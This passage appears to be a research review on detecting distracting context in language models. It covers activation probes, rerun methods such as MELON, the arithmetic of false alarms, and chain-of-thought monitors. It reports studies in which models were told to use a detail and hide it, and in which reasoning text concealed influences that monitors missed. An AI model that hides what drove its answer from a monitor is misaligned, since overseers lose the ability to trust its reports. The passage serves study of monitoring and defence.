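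The bigger problem for detecting distraction is that ReDeEP treats low use of the documents as the warning sign. Sun and colleagues assume that the documents are accurate and relevant. If a model copies "Ottawa" from an irrelevant document, the context score should be high, and the detector would rate the answer as safer. The paper's correction method strengthens copying heads and weakens late MLPs whenever the warning score is high, which could increase contextual entrainment if the prompt contains a distractor.

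### Changes in activations

Abdelnabi and colleagues, in *Get my drift?* (2024), compared a model's activations before and after it had read outside text. They recorded the vector at the last token of the input, once for the user's task alone and once for the task with the outside text:

Δh = h(task and outside text) − h(task)

They then trained classifiers on this difference to separate text with an injected instruction from text without one. Useful documents change the activations too, so a classifier has to learn which changes matter. A classifier for distractors would need training examples of helpful and irrelevant text instead.

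Classifiers of this kind easily learn the wrong feature. For comparison, Kawasaki and Lee trained a simple one on the last layer's activations. It scored 0.87–0.99 on new samples from the training dataset but averaged 0.58 on other datasets. They suggest that activations make overfitting easier because they contain more detail about particular words than attention weights do. Classifiers could also learn to identify the task: Dubanowska and colleagues found that a linear classifier could tell perfectly from Llama-2's activations whether a prompt belonged to the task with structured data. Even a signal that can be read from the activations may have little to do with the answer. For example, models represent claims of authority almost perfectly even when their answers barely depend on them.

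*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) comes closer to predicting influence. Its test set contains 70 groups of questions on which Qwen2.5-7B's answers are sensitive to a cue in the prompt and 65 on which they are stable. Its monitor uses the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts writing. It averages over four versions of each prompt, so the model has to process four prompts rather than one. The study compares the monitor with predictors that use only measurements from outside the model, such as prompt length and the answer's log-probability, and with a classifier that predicts whether the answer is correct. These comparisons matter because a monitor that only detected hard questions could also appear to detect sensitivity to cues.

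### Running the model again without a passage

The direct way to test whether a passage changed the answer is to remove it and run the model again. Removing each of ten passages in turn takes ten extra runs and can still miss an influence. If two passages both mention Asia, for example, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged because the other is still there. Testing every combination of ten passages would take 1,024 runs. If the model samples its answers, each set of passages also needs several runs to distinguish the passages' effect from chance.

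A related method, MELON, runs the model again with the outside text but without the user's request. As Kawasaki and Lee describe it, MELON flags an agent's action if the model takes the same action in both runs. This doubles the computation for each step. The method suits injected instructions, which can produce an action by themselves. It would probably miss most distractors, because a sentence about computers can't produce an answer about Germany's capital once the question is removed.

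Experimenters can also use the second run only to label training data, then train a monitor that needs just one run. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" to mathematics and common-sense questions. They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. The monitors received only the run with the hint.

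The most consistent monitor was a classifier trained on the activations at the answer's tokens. It worked whether the model reasoned in words, in unreadable internal vectors, or not at all. The monitors largely kept their accuracy on a new mathematics dataset but got worse on new common-sense questions. All the models had only about one billion parameters, and the experimenters had trained them further to exploit hints.

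The hints in this study gave the correct answer, so they were helpful context, not distractors. Ferreira and colleagues chose correct hints because a wrong hint's influence is too easy to detect. Without the hint, the models they checked gave a randomly chosen wrong answer less than 10% of the time on the common-sense questions and less than 1% of the time on the mathematics. An answer that matches a wrong hint is therefore already strong evidence that the hint influenced the model. Comparing the answer with the prompt in this way could also catch a distractor that the model copies, such as "Ottawa". It would miss "Japanese" after a sentence about a Honda, because that word isn't in the prompt.

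### Separating distraction from proper use

A model that uses a helpful document also attends to it, copies from it and changes its answer because of it, so these signs alone don't distinguish a distractor from a helpful document. The relational readers of Kukreja and colleagues attend far more to a correct answer than to unrelated text, so a detector based on their attention would flag helpful documents first. Rerunning the model without a document has the same limitation, because removing the document that states the answer should change the model's answer.

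A monitor for distraction therefore needs a separate judgement of which text is relevant, just as attention masking needs someone to specify which positions to mask. Niu and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Yoran and colleagues to remove irrelevant context with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. If the relevance judgement were fully reliable, a system could delete the irrelevant text before running the model and would hardly need a monitor. Monitoring is more useful when the judgement is uncertain and deleting a passage might remove information the model needs, because the system could keep the passage and check the model's answer only if the passage seems to have influenced it.

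### How many alarms would be correct

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if distraction is rare. Suppose that distractors change 5% of answers, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the unaffected answers. Out of 10,000 answers:

- distractors changed 500, and the detector flags 450 of them;
- the other 9,500 are unaffected, and the detector flags 950 of them.

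precision = 450 ÷ (450 + 950) ≈ 32%

About two thirds of the alarms are false. For half of all alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag at most about 4.7% of the unaffected answers.

AUROC values can make a detector look more useful than this. If the scores of affected and unaffected answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 90% of the affected answers performs as follows:

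| AUROC | Unaffected answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 10% |
| 0.66 | 76% | 6% |

Lookback Lens's best AUROC on a new task is 0.85, and its AUROC with fixed windows is 0.66. In the last row, answers that trigger an alarm are affected only slightly more often than answers overall, 5% of which are affected.

The detector in the first row could still save computation by selecting which answers to check. Rerunning only the flagged answers without the doubtful passages would take 1,400 extra runs instead of 10,000, and would cover 450 of the 500 affected answers. Rejecting every flagged answer would also discard 950 answers that no distractor had changed.

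### Whether written reasoning reveals the influence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of distraction. But Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that features of the prompt changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested whether this still happens in seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

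They added details that were irrelevant to the stated criteria of a task. For instance, a patient mentioned that Mercury was in retrograde before the model rated the case. In a second version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then checked the reasoning. The table shows how often it detected the influence, as a percentage of the cases where the detail had changed the model's behaviour:

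| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Instruction to use the detail and hide it | Mentioned in passing, with an instruction to focus on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 16 | 62 | 5 |
| Giving a rating | 57 | 68 | 25 |
| Choosing a software library | 93 | 94 | 57 |

In a fourth task, the correct answer was in the same position in every worked example, which led models to choose that position for the next question. The monitor detected this influence in only 5% of the changed answers from six models, but in 75% of those from Grok 3 Mini.

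These figures are probably higher than a monitor would reach in practice, because the experimenters told it exactly which detail to look for. The very low rate for choices between two options also doesn't prove that models hid a distraction, because one of the details in those choices was an airline's treatment of its workers, which some users would want a model to consider. The ratings are a clearer case, since Mercury's position has no bearing on a medical assessment.

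When the prompt told models to base their choice on practical factors (last column), detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the models changed their choices almost as often as before. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details can apparently keep a detail out of its reasoning text while leaving most of that detail's influence on the answer.

Detection improved when the model had to reason to use the detail. When Duzan and Stickland replaced a plain statement about an airline with a chain of facts about its parent company and contractors, scattered through the prompt, detection rose from 12% to 51% for choices between two options. Contextual entrainment needs no such chain because it raises a token's logit in a single pass through the model, so the model's reasoning is less likely to mention it.

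A model's written reasoning can still reveal an influence when it contradicts the answer. In the mathematics problems that Ferreira and colleagues used, the written steps could lead to one number while the model gave the hinted one. Monitors that read the reasoning did as well on these problems as the classifier trained on activations. They did worse than the classifier on the common-sense questions, perhaps because plausible reasoning can support more than one answer.

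How well such monitoring will work is hard to predict from a model's other abilities. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning with how much that reasoning reveals. Some tests involved hints and remembered details about the user. The relationship between the two varied with the kind of instruction and the test.

Outside monitors may also lack access to a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave API users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Duzan and Stickland also had only summaries for the three Claude models, so their monitor could not detect any mention that a summary left out.
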